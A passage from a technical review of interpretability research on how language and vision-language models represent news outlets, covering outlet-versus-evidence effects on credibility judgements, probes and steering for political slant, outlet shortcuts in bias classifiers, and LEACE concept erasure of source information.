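| Low-rated | red-flag | −4.21 | −6.99 |

Whenever the outlet and the evidence conflicted, the model's answer to the credibility question followed the outlet. It answered "Yes" for an article with red flags from a highly rated outlet and "No" for a well-sourced article from a low-rated one. In a regression, the standardised effects were 2.92 for the outlet and 1.62 for the evidence, a ratio of 1.79 (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.36). Half of the screenshots fall on each side of both comparisons, so each effect is half the average gap in score, which is about 5.8 points for the outlet and 3.2 for the evidence.

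On the question about citations, the standardised effect was 4.71 for the evidence and −0.13 for the outlet. The model's answers therefore reflected the quality of the sourcing almost regardless of the outlet. Liao and Cao conclude that the model defers to the outlet even though it can assess the evidence.

The credibility question weakens this conclusion because it is about a *news source*, not the article. A person who saw one badly sourced article in the *New York Times* might still reasonably answer "Yes". A question about whether the article's claims are well supported would be a fairer test of deference.

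The ratio also depends on the examples. The outlets range from the *New York Times* to the *Enquirer*, whereas the two versions of an article contain the same facts. With more similar outlets or an openly absurd article, the evidence could easily outweigh the outlet. Page style is also confounded with the outlet here, but it probably matters less. If page style adds 0.76 points, as it did with a generic masthead, subtracting this would still leave a ratio of about 1.6.

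Liao and Cao computed a ratio they call the Source-Override Index for five cues in seven models. A value above 1 means the cue moved the credibility score more than the evidence did. The ratio is more useful for comparing cues within one model.

| Model | Outlet name | Page format | Web address | Authority in text | Author |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 3.44 | 0.37 | 1.93 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
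| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.79 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| InternVL3-2B | 1.27 | 1.12 | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| InternVL3-8B | 1.64 | 0.78 | 1.33 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| InternVL3-14B | 1.34 | 0.21 | 3.13 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
| LLaVA-OV-7B | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| SmolVLM-2B | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.36 |

The outlet's name outweighed the evidence in five of the seven models. The web address, either nytimes.com or infowars.com on an otherwise generic page, did so in four. The web address test is cleaner evidence that the outlet's identity matters, because it keeps the layout fixed. A byline naming the famous reporter Bob Woodward had little effect in most models, and the same was true of an attribution to a named expert.

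Liao and Cao conclude that only the outlet's identity can override the evidence, but page format had a slightly larger effect than the outlet in InternVL3-2B and nearly as large an effect in LLaVA-OV-7B. The question may also explain the byline's weak effect, since a well-known author is better evidence about the article than about the publication.

### Steering and plain instructions

Liao and Cao trained a sparse autoencoder at layer 20 and found a feature active on pages from the *Enquirer*, the *Sun* and the *Mirror*. Adding its direction to the activation for *New York Times* pages lowered their credibility score by 3.63 points. A feature for highly rated outlets raised the *Enquirer*'s score by 1.62 points.

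Steering with the low-credibility direction reduced the outlet's influence. Without steering, a red-flag article scored 5.79 points higher under a highly rated outlet's name than under a low-rated one's. Steering the highly rated pages cut this gap by 41%, to 3.44 points, and the model kept 75% of its sensitivity to the evidence. The direction also lowered the scores of highly rated outlets that were not used to choose it, such as NPR and the Associated Press, at 61% of the original rate.

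This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that it specifically represents the outlet. A direction that made "No" more likely would also lower the scores of the highly rated pages while leaving most of the difference between good and bad articles intact. Steering the model on an unrelated yes/no question would help rule this out. Liao and Cao also cite the unchanged scores of the low-rated pages as a sign of selectivity, but they didn't steer those pages.

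A plain instruction in the prompt to weigh only the evidence and ignore the outlet worked better. It cut the gap by 89%, to 0.65 points, and raised the effect of the evidence within highly rated outlets from 3.29 to 8.02 points. The model evidently had the necessary information and used it when the prompt required it.

A similar instruction hardly helped in the AllSides experiment, possibly because those articles came from professional newsrooms and probably differed less in sourcing than the red-flag and well-sourced versions did. The model can still choose based on the outlet's name when the evidence doesn't clearly favor one article.

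Models can also fail to use evidence that they are able to assess well. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six language models a workplace chat in which four participants disagreed about a number, such as a customer retention rate. One participant supported an estimate with a description of the method and an impossibly narrow confidence interval. All six models nearly always caught the error when they were shown that claim alone and asked to review its statistics. But in the chat, the impossible interval influenced their estimates almost as much as a valid one did.

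The scale for a participant's influence runs from 0, where the model's estimate follows the other participants, to 1, where it follows that participant. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.67 with impossible statistics and 0.68 with valid ones. A checklist that named the exact errors to look for lowered these scores to 0.28 and 0.50.

Pradhan and Goley call the result blanket scepticism because trust in valid statistics fell too, but that seems too strong for some of the models. In GPT-5.4, the checklist lowered the influence of impossible statistics from 0.48 to 0.26 but that of valid ones only from 0.58 to 0.54, so it helped the model tell them apart.

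Their probes suggest that the problem can arise before the readout. They probed Qwen 32B and OLMo 3.1 32B at layer 8 of 64, training on one subject area, such as marketing, and testing on another. When the model saw a claim in isolation, the probes separated valid from impossible statistics with an average AUC of 0.87 in Qwen and 0.88 in OLMo, after correcting for cases where the direction was reversed. At the end of the four-person chat prompt, the averages were 0.52 and 0.56, close to chance. A probe there for a sign of credibility, whether the method sounded legitimate, still reached 0.83 and 0.92. The study doesn't involve news outlets, but it shows that a model that can judge evidence in one setting may not have that judgement available in another.

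### Do the outlet and the evidence share a pathway?

Liao and Cao also used patching to compare how the outlet and the evidence affect the credibility answer. They made one set of swaps between pages with the same article but different outlets, and another between pages with the same outlet but different versions of the article. Averaged over layers 19 to 21, the transfer was 0.76 for the outlet and 0.75 for the evidence (95% confidence interval for the difference: −0.03 to 0.05). The values were also nearly identical at each layer (0.46 for both at layer 18, and 0.86 and 0.85 at layer 20).

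The researchers conclude that the signals from the outlet and the evidence pass through a shared pathway, and that the outlet has more effect because its signal is larger. The full difference in score was 10.4 points for the outlet swaps and 3.6 points for the evidence swaps.

Equal transfer doesn't show that the model represents the outlet and the evidence in the same way. Suppose the last token's activation contains one number for the outlet and a separate number for the evidence, and later layers compute

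credibility = 3 × outlet + 1 × evidence

Patching replaces the whole activation, including both the number for the outlet and the number for the evidence. If the pages differ only in outlet or only in evidence, the score therefore moves all the way to the donor's score, and the transfer is 1. The transfer is also 1 in both cases if the model has already added the two numbers into a single credibility number. The outlet's larger weight doesn't change this, because each transfer is a share of the full score difference between that pair of pages.

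The measured transfers suggest that information about the outlet and information about the evidence reach the last token at roughly the same layers, and that both affect the same answer from there. They don't show that the two share a subspace, because the outlet and the evidence could be represented along the same directions, perpendicular ones or anything in between.

The outlet swaps may have been less well controlled than the swap between the *Mail* and the *Enquirer*. Two outlets with the same page style differ by at most 6.07 points on average, so a difference of 10.4 points suggests that these swaps compared outlets with different page styles. If so, the layout caused some of the transfer. Transfer at layer 18 was also 0.46, compared with 0.05 in the earlier experiment, so the depth at which the outlet takes effect depends somewhat on the pages being compared.

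The question about citations suggests that the model represents the outlet and the evidence separately at some point. If the screenshot comes before the question in the prompt, as is usual, the image activations can't depend on the question. The same activations have to support one answer that depends strongly on the outlet and another that almost ignores it, so they can't contain only a combined credibility score. The model may still combine the outlet and the evidence later, at the last token. Testing this would require patching individual directions instead of the whole activation.

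## Is an outlet's political slant represented separately from its topics?

Researchers usually rate political slant for an outlet as a whole, but readers notice it in the loaded wording and choice of topic of individual articles. A probe that predicts slant might therefore be detecting the outlet, its vocabulary or the topics it covers most.

A probe may rank outlets correctly by political slant without detecting the slant of any individual article. Suppose it scores every article on border security +0.4 (right) and every article on climate change −0.4 (left), whatever the article argues. If an outlet devotes three quarters of its articles on these two topics to border security, it averages +0.2, and an outlet with the opposite mix averages −0.2.

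An outlet can be slanted in what it chooses to report, so its topics can be part of its slant. *Towards Corpus-Scale Discovery of Selection Biases in News Coverage* (2023) represents outlets by what they choose to report about 20 frequently mentioned pairs of entities, and tests whether a classifier can predict their political leaning from those choices. Holding the topic fixed leaves a narrower kind of slant, the position an outlet takes on a given subject.

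### From lawmakers to news outlets

In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) used prompts with no article or topic. They asked three chat models for a statement by each of 552 US politicians, almost all members of the 2019–2021 Congress, and recorded the activations at the end of "In 2019, [name] said that". They then trained linear probes to predict each politician's DW-NOMINATE score, which political scientists calculate from voting records on a scale from −1 (liberal) to 1 (conservative).

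Attention in each layer consists of parallel units called heads. Each probe read the output of one head rather than the residual stream, so a model with 32 layers of 32 heads had 1,024 probes. A head's output shows only what that head adds to the last token at that layer.

Kim and colleagues then applied the same probes, without retraining, to 400 popular US news outlets. This time the prompt ended with "[outlet] reported that". They compared the predictions with ratings from Ad Fontes Media, which averages the scores that politically mixed panels give to an outlet's individual articles. The table gives rank correlations, where 1 means the predictions and ratings put the outlets in the same order. The last two columns use the average prediction of the 32 best heads.

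| Model (32 layers) | Layer of best head | Lawmakers, best head | Lawmakers, 32 heads | Outlets, 32 heads |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7b-chat | 15 | 0.854 | 0.870 | 0.798 |
| Mistral-7b-instruct | 16 | 0.846 | 0.864 | 0.764 |
| Vicuna-7b | 24 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.720 |

An appendix reports 0.765 instead of 0.798 for Llama 2 on outlets. The exact layer of the best head is also not very informative, since a head at layer 17 of Vicuna reached 0.859. With shuffled labels, the best head scored only about 0.15. Non-linear probes did no better overall than linear ones.

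Much of the probes' success with lawmakers could come from telling Democrats from Republicans. If two equally large parties don't overlap on the scale, a probe that separates them perfectly but orders the members of each party at random has an average rank correlation of 0.75. The probes scored higher, so they probably also captured some differences within the parties.

The transfer to outlets is good evidence for a shared axis of slant, because the probes were never trained on outlets and so can't have memorised their ratings. But the axis gives two outlets with the same slant the same number. If the model distinguishes them, it must do so along other directions.

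The prompts also named the outlets. A model may have learned that Fox News is conservative, just as it learned this about a senator, without being able to detect slant in an article. *Probing Political Ideology in Large Language Models* (Zhang, 2025) comes closer to testing this ability. Steering along directions learned from lawmakers changed how models judged the political bias of texts, though steering might shift the answers without changing how the model represents the text.

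Leaving topics out of the prompts doesn't fully remove topic information from the activations either. The last token's activation helps predict the next words, and the model may predict different subjects after "Fox News reported that" than after the same phrase with another outlet's name. A probe could use that difference.

### Steering on a fixed issue

Kim and colleagues' steering experiment partly addresses this problem, because the prompt sets the topic. They asked the models for statements on nine issues, such as abortion, immigration and gun control. While the model wrote, they added ασθ to the output of each of the most predictive heads, where θ is the probe's weights, σ is the estimated standard deviation of the activations, and α sets the strength and direction. GPT-4o then rated the slant of each text. On a sample of 21 texts, its ratings agreed closely with the average rating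 from ten human raters with differing political views.

With at least 64 heads steered, the steering strength α had a correlation of 0.607 with the slant of the text in Llama 2, 0.396 in Mistral and 0.381 in Vicuna. Steering shifted the slant as expected on every issue, though less for free speech and trust in science than for immigration and abortion, so the steering direction can't just select a broad topic. It may still select aspects of a topic, since Llama 2 emphasised injustice and inequality in its statement on immigration when steered left, and national security when steered right.

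Steering Llama 2's heads in layers 1 to 21 worked (a correlation of 0.540), but steering those in layers 22 to 32 had no effect (−0.022). One of the ten most predictive heads was in layer 26, with a correlation of 0.840 for lawmakers. Slant can therefore be read from later heads even though steering them barely affects the text. This may be partly because fewer of the steered heads are in the later layers and little computation remains after those layers.

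### How much comes from the name

In the Brown University thesis *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, Nourji (2026) tested how much of this signal comes from politicians' names alone. As a control, Nourji prompted the model to reverse the letters of a US politician's name, a task unrelated to politics. Nourji also trained new probes on 695 members of the European Parliament of 1999–2004, using left–right scores based on their votes. Neither set of prompts mentioned a topic. The table gives the best head's rank correlation.

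| Prompts | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US politicians, statement | 0.854 | 0.881 | 0.833 |
| US politicians, name reversal | 0.771 | 0.682 | 0.692 |
| European Parliament, statement | 0.415 | 0.667 | 0.458 |

Most of the US signal is present even when the model only has to reverse a name. Asking the model for a political statement adds 0.08 to 0.20. The same probably applies to outlets, so a probe that finds slant after "[outlet] reported that" may mainly detect the reputation attached to the name.

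The European scores are much lower. The age of the data can't be the main reason, since the correlations for US politicians from 1999 to 2005 were still 0.80 to 0.87. Nourji suggests that European politicians appear less often in English training text, and that the European left–right scale may not match the American one.

The heads that were good at predicting US ideology were also good at predicting European ideology. Nourji ranked all heads by their scores in each setting, and the two rankings correlated at 0.85 to 0.92. Their correlations with the name-reversal ranking were only 0.48 to 0.62. Nourji interprets this as a partially shared structure for political ideology.

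A simpler explanation is that certain heads carry many kinds of information about a person to the last token. They would then rank highly for both parliaments, and perhaps also for a politician's age or home region. The name-reversal control doesn't rule this out, because its prompt sets a different task, for which the model may use different heads. Probing for a non-political trait with the original prompts would be a better control. Even if the same heads encode ideology in both settings, they could use different directions.

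Applying a US probe to foreign politicians tests whether the direction is the same across countries. Kim and colleagues tried this on 411 political parties outside the United States and found a rank correlation of 0.531. The correlation was 0.920 in New Zealand and 0.845 in the United Kingdom, but negative in some countries. A slant probe trained on US politicians may therefore misplace a European newspaper, even if the model represents that newspaper's slant well.

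### A partisan direction in text

In *The Amplifying Mirror*, Tam (2026) ran Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 190,491 tweets that members of Congress posted between 2016 and 2023. At each layer, Tam trained a linear probe on the last token's residual stream to predict the author's party from a single tweet.

The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in layers 0 to 4, passed 0.92 at layer 14 of 32, and later reached 0.945. This fits Kim and colleagues' results, because information that attention heads add in the middle layers can stay in the residual stream in later layers. When Tam asked the model directly, it named the right party for only 64.4% of the tweets.

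Tam concludes that an abstract political representation forms in the middle layers. But a last-token probe could produce a similar curve because attention gradually brings information from the rest of the tweet into the last token, even if word counts could identify the party just as well. Comparing the probes with a classifier trained on word counts, and with probes on averaged activations, would help distinguish the two explanations.

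Topic is a larger problem, because Republicans and Democrats tweet about different subjects and Tam reports no test that balances subjects across the parties. A sparse autoencoder at layer 18 suggests that the probe uses these differences. Of the ten features with the most weight in predicting party, five corresponded to recognisable political content, and some of these combined a topic with a position on it. One responded to tweets attacking the administration over the tax authority, immigration enforcement, censorship and energy policy, and Republicans wrote all 30 of the tweets that activated it most. Another responded to voting rights and democracy, and Democrats wrote all of its top 30 tweets.

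Tam also does not report testing on members of Congress who were left out of training. Because a few hundred people wrote so many tweets, a probe could learn individual members' habits, such as a favourite slogan, just as a probe for slant in news could learn to recognise individual outlets.

Scoring tweets along the direction from the average Democratic activation to the average Republican one gave an AUC of just 0.715 at layer 18. The trained probe reached 0.945 (0.935 in cross-validation), and Tam takes the gap as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the probe also scores tweets along a single direction, defined by its weights. A likelier explanation is that tweets differ along the first direction for many reasons besides party, including subject, and that the trained probe gives less weight to some of those differences.

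Tam then steered the model along the probe's direction at layer 18 while it completed 150 prompts on contested issues. In completions of "Medicare for All would", the topic again stayed the same while the position changed. Steering left produced a description of universal coverage as fairer and more effective, and steering right produced "a nightmare for taxpayers".

Other examples are less clear. Both completions of "Repealing Obamacare would" opposed repeal. On adding judges to the Supreme Court, the left-steered completion attributed criticism of the idea to Barack Obama, while the right-steered one called it a power grab by Trump but argued that a larger court would be constitutional. Tam calls the effects systematic but supports this with selected examples, whereas Kim and colleagues rated all their outputs.

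The steered text also suggests that the model links slant and source. When asked what the American Dream means today, the model described a book by Ta-Nehisi Coates when steered left and an episode of *The Federalist Radio Hour*, a conservative podcast, when steered right. On the minimum wage, it cited the Economic Policy Institute when steered left and the Cato Institute when steered right. Steering with a direction learned from politicians' tweets can therefore make the model more likely to mention particular sources, but this doesn't show that the direction identifies the source of a text the model reads.

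### Classifiers that learn the outlet

A slant probe for news needs labelled articles, and the easiest way to label them is to give each article its outlet's rating. Such ratings are widely available, and *A Multi-View Media Profiling Suite* (2026) adds a collection of about 2,600 outlets rated on five-point scales for political bias and factual reporting. These ratings are appropriate for outlets but not necessarily for individual articles.

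Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, tested what classifiers learn from such labels, using 27,327 articles from the collection by Baly and colleagues. Baly and colleagues say the collection's labels apply to individual articles, while Chun and colleagues say they come from the outlets. In practice the difference is small, because nearly all the labels match the outlet's.

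Chun and colleagues trained six classifiers to label articles as left, centre or right. They then froze each one, replaced its final layer with a new linear layer, and trained that layer to name the outlet. This amounts to a linear probe on the classifier's representation of the article. The classifiers predicted the political label with 78% to 87% accuracy, and the probes predicted the outlet with 54% to 78% accuracy. RoBERTa scored highest on both.

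The collection has 24 outlets with at least 100 articles each. If the outlets were equally large and the representation contained only the political label, the best strategy would be to always guess the same outlet for a given label, which would be right 12.5% of the time. The outlets differ in size, so the true baseline is higher, but probably not high enough to explain a score of 78%.

This test shows that the representations contain information about the outlet, but not that the classifiers use it. RoBERTa's activations might have identified the outlets equally well before it was trained on political labels, because it had already learned from large amounts of text.

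To test for use, Chun and colleagues added a sentence typical of one outlet to the start of an article from an outlet with a different political leaning. Some of these sentences were boilerplate, such as Politico's "You can unsubscribe at any time." Others reflected an outlet's style, such as the double dashes common in Fox News articles. Adding one such sentence to a long article shouldn't change the article's political position.

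The inserted sentences changed the label in 62% of cases on average for BERT and 57% for RoBERTa. The average was 53% for a classifier that read sentence vectors from an unmodified RoBERTa, so the weakness also appears when the language model stays fixed. Boilerplate from The Hill changed at most 18% of labels in any of the six classifiers, but sentences in its style changed at least 76%.

These averages overstate the effect of a typical cue, because they include only the most effective half of the boilerplate sentences and the most effective 5% of the stylistic ones. A comparison with neutral sentences selected the same way would show how much of the effect depends on the outlet. The experiment still shows that cues with little political meaning can change the label. Rates this high would be hard to explain if the classifiers relied mainly on an article's argument.

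Training on outlet-based labels can favour a classifier that recognises the outlet over one that correctly identifies every article's position. Suppose that 20% of articles take a different position from their outlet's usual one. A classifier that identified every position correctly would then match the labels only 80% of the time. One of Chun and colleagues' networks, trained to name the outlet, was right 84% of the time. Giving each article the usual leaning of the predicted outlet would therefore match the labels at least 84% of the time, and more often if the network tends to confuse outlets with the same leaning.

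Chun and colleagues used a random split, which doesn't reveal the problem. When they discouraged their model from using outlet cues, its accuracy on the political labels fell from about 80% to between 63% and 68%. Part of this drop comes from losing a shortcut. Some of it may come from losing real evidence of slant, since an outlet's preferred words can also express its politics. The two effects can't be separated when the labels are taken from the outlet.

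### Designs that separate slant, outlet and topic

Testing on new outlets prevents a classifier from scoring well by memorising each outlet's leaning. Kamal (2023), in *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations*, did this and reached up to 73% accuracy. But if right-leaning outlets generally cover different topics from left-leaning ones, a classifier can still use topic as a shortcut on outlets it has never seen.

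Separating an article's slant from its outlet requires ratings of individual articles, especially ones that depart from the outlet's usual position. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) uses BASIL, a collection that records each article's publisher and a human annotator's judgement of its leaning. If a right-leaning outlet publishes a left-leaning article, a probe that detects the article's slant should classify it as left-leaning, while one that only recognizes the outlet would classify it as right-leaning.

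Training the slant probe on several outlets' coverage of the same event would hold the topic roughly constant, and testing it on other events would show whether it had learned more than the positions taken in one debate. If the probe also worked on new outlets and gave similar scores to two outlets that a second probe could tell apart, that would be good evidence that the model has an axis for slant distinct from outlet identity. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, report separating related political concepts in the activations of eight open models, so probes may be able to make finer distinctions than left and right.

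None of the studies by Kim and colleagues, Nourji, Tam, and Chun and colleagues combined these controls. The steering results support a direction for slant that is at least partly separate from broad topic, since steering can change the position while the issue stays the same. It remains unclear whether language models represent slant separately from the outlet when a news article doesn't include the outlet's name.

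## Can source information be removed while content is kept?

If a model represents an article's source separately from its content, a researcher should be able to delete the source from the model's vectors and keep the content. Concept erasure attempts this with a fixed mathematical operation on the vectors, without changing the model. Fan, Sachan and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium Is Not the Message*, tried it on text embeddings from ten models. (They are a different group from the Fan and colleagues who studied web addresses.)

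Information about a text's source interferes when researchers use embeddings to find documents with similar content. Fan and colleagues pooled senators' tweets with summaries of congressional bills and grouped them by similarity. Some groups were mostly tweets and others mostly bills, even though the tweets and bills shared subjects such as immigration.

### Source terms in the similarity of two documents

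Fan and colleagues assume that an embedding x is a sum of four parts:

x = z + c + u + e

Here z is the contribution of the content, c is that of the known source, u is that of other influences nobody has recorded, and e is noise. Each part averages zero over the collection, and no two parts are correlated. The similarity of two documents is the dot product of their embeddings, which multiplies matching coordinates and adds up the results. Multiplying out the two sums gives

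x₁·x₂ = z₁·z₂ + c₁·c₂ + z₁·c₂ + c₁·z₂ + (terms with u or e)

Only z₁·z₂ compares the documents' content. The source term c₁·c₂ makes two documents from the same source more similar, whatever they are about. Suppose a shared topic adds 0.3 to the similarity and a shared source adds 0.4. Two bills on different subjects then score 0.4, while a bill and a tweet on the same subject score 0.3, so a clustering algorithm will group the documents by source.

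The cross terms z₁·c₂ and c₁·z₂ matter when content and source point partly in the same direction. For example, a newspaper report about a vote in Congress might look similar to all bill summaries because its subject and their format both involve legislative vocabulary.

### How LEACE removes a source

To remove the source, Fan and colleagues use least-squares concept erasure, a method from *LEACE* by Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023). It rests on a theorem about linear probes: they can't do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average vector is the same for every source. (The theorem covers probes that minimise a convex loss, as the usual ones do.) Equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the vectors and the source labels. If outlet j supplies a share pⱼ of the articles, and μⱼ is the average vector of its articles, then

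Cov(x, outlet j) = pⱼ (μⱼ − μ)

where μ is the average over all articles. This is zero only when the outlet's average equals the overall one.

Many operations meet this condition, including the useless one of setting every vector to zero. LEACE considers all operations r that multiply x by a fixed matrix and add a fixed vector. Among those with Cov(r(x), source) = 0, it picks the one with the smallest average squared change, E‖r(x) − x‖². The solution is

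r(x) = x − W⁻¹ P W (x − μ)

The matrix W = Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the vectors, whitens the data, which means that it gives every direction a variance of 1 and makes the coordinates uncorrelated. W⁻¹ undoes the whitening, or a pseudo-inverse does if Σ has no inverse. P is the perpendicular projection onto the source directions in the whitened space, which are the columns of W Cov(x, source). LEACE centres and whitens a vector x, projects it onto these directions, converts the result back to the original coordinates, and subtracts it from x. With k sources, it removes at most k − 1 dimensions, so it removes only one for two outlets.

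### What happens to the topic

Suppose the whitened space has two dimensions, with the source along (1, 0) and the topic along (0.5, 0.866). Both directions have length 1, and the angle between them is 60 degrees. Erasing the source sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves (0, 0.866) for the topic. The topic's squared length falls from 1 to 0.75, so the topic signal loses a quarter of its strength. The loss depends on the angle, ranging from zero when the directions are perpendicular to the whole signal when they are parallel.

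In whitened space, the cosine of the angle, here 0.5, is the correlation between the best linear prediction of the source and the best linear prediction of the topic. The squared length of the topic vector is the share of the variation in the topic label that a linear regression can explain. Erasing the source removes a quarter (0.5²) of that squared length, so a topic regression that explained 80% of the variation before the erasure would explain 60% afterwards.

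How much content is lost when source information is erased depends on the collection of texts as well as the model. If one outlet prints mostly politics and another mostly sport, outlet and topic are correlated, so erasing the outlet also removes some information about topic, even if the model represents the two completely separately. If both outlets covered the same mix of topics, erasing the outlet from the same model's representations might remove no topic information.

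Erasing one attribute can have little effect on predictions of another, even when the two are correlated. Belrose and colleagues erased gender from BERT's embeddings of short biographies, in which gender and profession are correlated. A classifier's accuracy at predicting profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and retraining the classifier on the erased embeddings raised it to 78.1%.

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) offers a variant of LEACE for researchers who know which content they want to keep. The variant also requires the covariance between the vectors and a wanted label, such as topic, to stay the same. In the two-dimensional example, it restores the topic direction to its full length. This helps a program that compares the vectors directly, but not a newly trained topic probe, because only one dimension survives with either method and the probe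 can adjust its weights to compensate for any stretching.

### Grouping documents after erasure

Fan and colleagues tested LEACE on newspaper articles, summaries of congressional bills, and presidential executive orders. Political scientists had assigned the documents to 21 policy categories, such as education. The researchers used a standard algorithm to sort the embeddings into 21 clusters, before and after erasing source information. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of documents whose category is the most common one in their cluster. The table shows four of the ten models.

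| Model | Bills and newspapers | Orders and newspapers | Bills and orders | All three |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 0.346 → 0.507 | 0.329 → 0.463 | 0.391 → 0.448 | 0.269 → 0.411 |
| GIST-small | 0.380 → 0.549 | 0.421 → 0.515 | 0.422 → 0.513 | 0.330 → 0.483 |
| E5-small | 0.260 → 0.414 | 0.289 → 0.290 | 0.319 → 0.422 | 0.237 → 0.356 |
| E5-large | 0.224 → 0.373 | 0.273 → 0.283 | 0.327 → 0.366 | 0.211 → 0.297 |

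Purity rose for every model and every combination of sources. The adjusted Rand index, which is 0 for chance agreement with the categories and 1 for perfect agreement, also rose for MiniLM on bills and newspapers, from 0.148 to 0.268. Enough content evidently survived the erasure to shape the clusters once the source no longer dominated them.

The two E5 models in the table barely improved on orders and newspapers. The clusters also remained far from the official categories. Even in the best result, 0.549, 45% of the documents were in a cluster that mostly contained another category.

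### Finding the same court case in another source

Summaries of US Supreme Court cases come closer to a crossed design, because Wikipedia and the legal services LexisNexis and Oyez often cover the same cases. For each summary, Fan and colleagues checked whether the most similar document in the whole pool was the other source's summary of the same case. The table gives the share of summaries for which this was true, before and after erasing source information.

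| Model | LexisNexis and Wikipedia | LexisNexis and Oyez | Oyez and Wikipedia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MiniLM | 0.231 → 0.313 | 0.651 → 0.693 | 0.623 → 0.747 |
| GIST-large | 0.305 → 0.414 | 0.787 → 0.834 | 0.760 → 0.826 |
| E5-base | 0.188 → 0.341 | 0.575 → 0.758 | 0.371 → 0.737 |

For E5-base, erasure nearly doubled the success rate on Oyez and Wikipedia. The task requires matching individual cases, so the embeddings must still contain fairly specific content after erasure, beyond a general topic such as free speech.

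Much of what the eraser removed is probably format. Wikipedia's summaries tend to open with the case name, a citation, and a stock phrase identifying the case as a Supreme Court decision. Short summaries that contained little beyond the ruling changed most, and longer ones with facts, context and quotations changed least. Removing format suits the study's purpose, but format is a coarser marker of source than the differences in house style between two newspapers.

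The improvement was also larger where one direction accounted for more of the variation among the embeddings, with a correlation of 0.79 across the court and news datasets. Deleting that direction worked about as well as LEACE for the E5 models on the court summaries, but helped MiniLM little or not at all. So in the E5 models, the source seems to have been the largest single difference between the documents.

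### News in several languages, and the outlet itself

The largest gains came from erasing language instead of source. Fan and colleagues paired German and Italian summaries of Swiss court decisions, and erasing language raised E5-large's success rate from 0.175 to 0.826. They also paired English news articles with articles about similar events in Spanish, German or Chinese. Erasing language raised the rate from 0.466 to 0.601 for E5-base and from 0.150 to 0.277 for MiniLM. The paired news articles also came from different outlets, but the eraser used only the language labels.

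One experiment with pairs of English articles erased information about the news outlet, but this brought no improvement. Fan and colleagues point out that the articles came from dozens of outlets, many of which supplied only a few.

LEACE gives every outlet the same average embedding, which is a problem when an outlet supplies very few articles. If an outlet supplies a single article, that article's embedding is the outlet's average, so LEACE replaces it with the average of the whole collection and erases everything specific to the article. If an outlet supplies two articles, LEACE places them at equal distances on opposite sides of the overall average, regardless of their topics. The failure is therefore weak evidence about whether embeddings can separate an outlet from its content. Fan and colleagues suggest merging similar outlets into larger groups, such as local and national newspapers.

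Erasing source information did little damage to the embeddings for other purposes. On 16 unrelated benchmarks for legal search, news search and sentence similarity, neither an eraser fitted to bills and newspapers nor one fitted to LexisNexis and Wikipedia lowered any score by more than 0.01. This is reassuring but unsurprising, since each eraser removes one of several hundred dimensions.

### What remains of the source

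A linear probe finds nothing after a successful erasure, but the source may still be there. Take the earlier corpus in which politics makes up 80% of outlet A's articles and 20% of outlet B's, with sport as the rest. Suppose each vector contains only two numbers: topic, which is 1 for politics and −1 for sport, and outlet, which is 1 for A and −1 for B. Their correlation is 0.6, so erasing the outlet costs the topic signal 0.6², or 36%, of its squared length. LEACE leaves a single number per article, topic − 0.6 × outlet:

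| | Outlet A | Outlet B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Politics | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Sport | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The average for A is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × (−1.6) = 0, and the average for B is also 0, so the erasure has worked by its own standard. But among political articles, the number is always 0.4 for A and 1.6 for B, so a probe trained only on politics would identify the outlet every time. A nonlinear probe could identify the outlet without being given the topic, because each of the four values belongs to only one outlet.

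In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) prove that this conflict is unavoidable. Suppose an eraser also made the outlets' averages equal within each topic. The overall average for A would then be 80% of the politics average plus 20% of the sport average, and the proportions would be reversed for B. The two overall averages could be equal only if the politics and sport averages were equal, but then a linear probe could no longer detect the topic. As long as topic and outlet are associated, a researcher who wants to keep the topic has to choose between hiding the outlet overall and hiding it within each topic.

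He and colleagues tested this on image embeddings. They used LEACE to erase one facial attribute at a time, then looked for it among faces that shared a second attribute. Across 85 pairs of attributes, traces of the erased attribute remained in all four models. An overall test and a within-group test disagreed more when the two attributes were more closely associated.

They also propose a version of LEACE that removes only the differences within each group. For news, this would prevent a linear probe from telling outlets apart within a topic, though anyone could still guess the outlet from the topic. This version may be better for studying content, because it keeps information about a topic even when one outlet covers that topic more than others do. It requires topic labels as well as outlet labels.

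Nonlinear traces are harder to remove. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, try to give every class the same distribution of vectors, not just the same average. One of their datasets consists of tweets labelled as African-American or Standard American English, a distinction closer to an unstated source than most examples in this literature. Their method removes more dimensions than LEACE, and the researcher must choose how much other information to lose. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) examines the same trade-off and finds it more favourable in more capable language models, whose representations are better disentangled. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can block every nonlinear probe without damaging the vectors, unless they know in detail how the data came about.

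All of these methods also need a label for whatever they remove. Erasing the outlet from the sum x = z + c + u + e leaves u in place, so an unrecorded difference, such as that between staff reports and reprinted agency copy, would still affect the similarities. Fan and colleagues tried to generate such labels automatically, but this did not improve the results.

### Applying the eraser layer by layer

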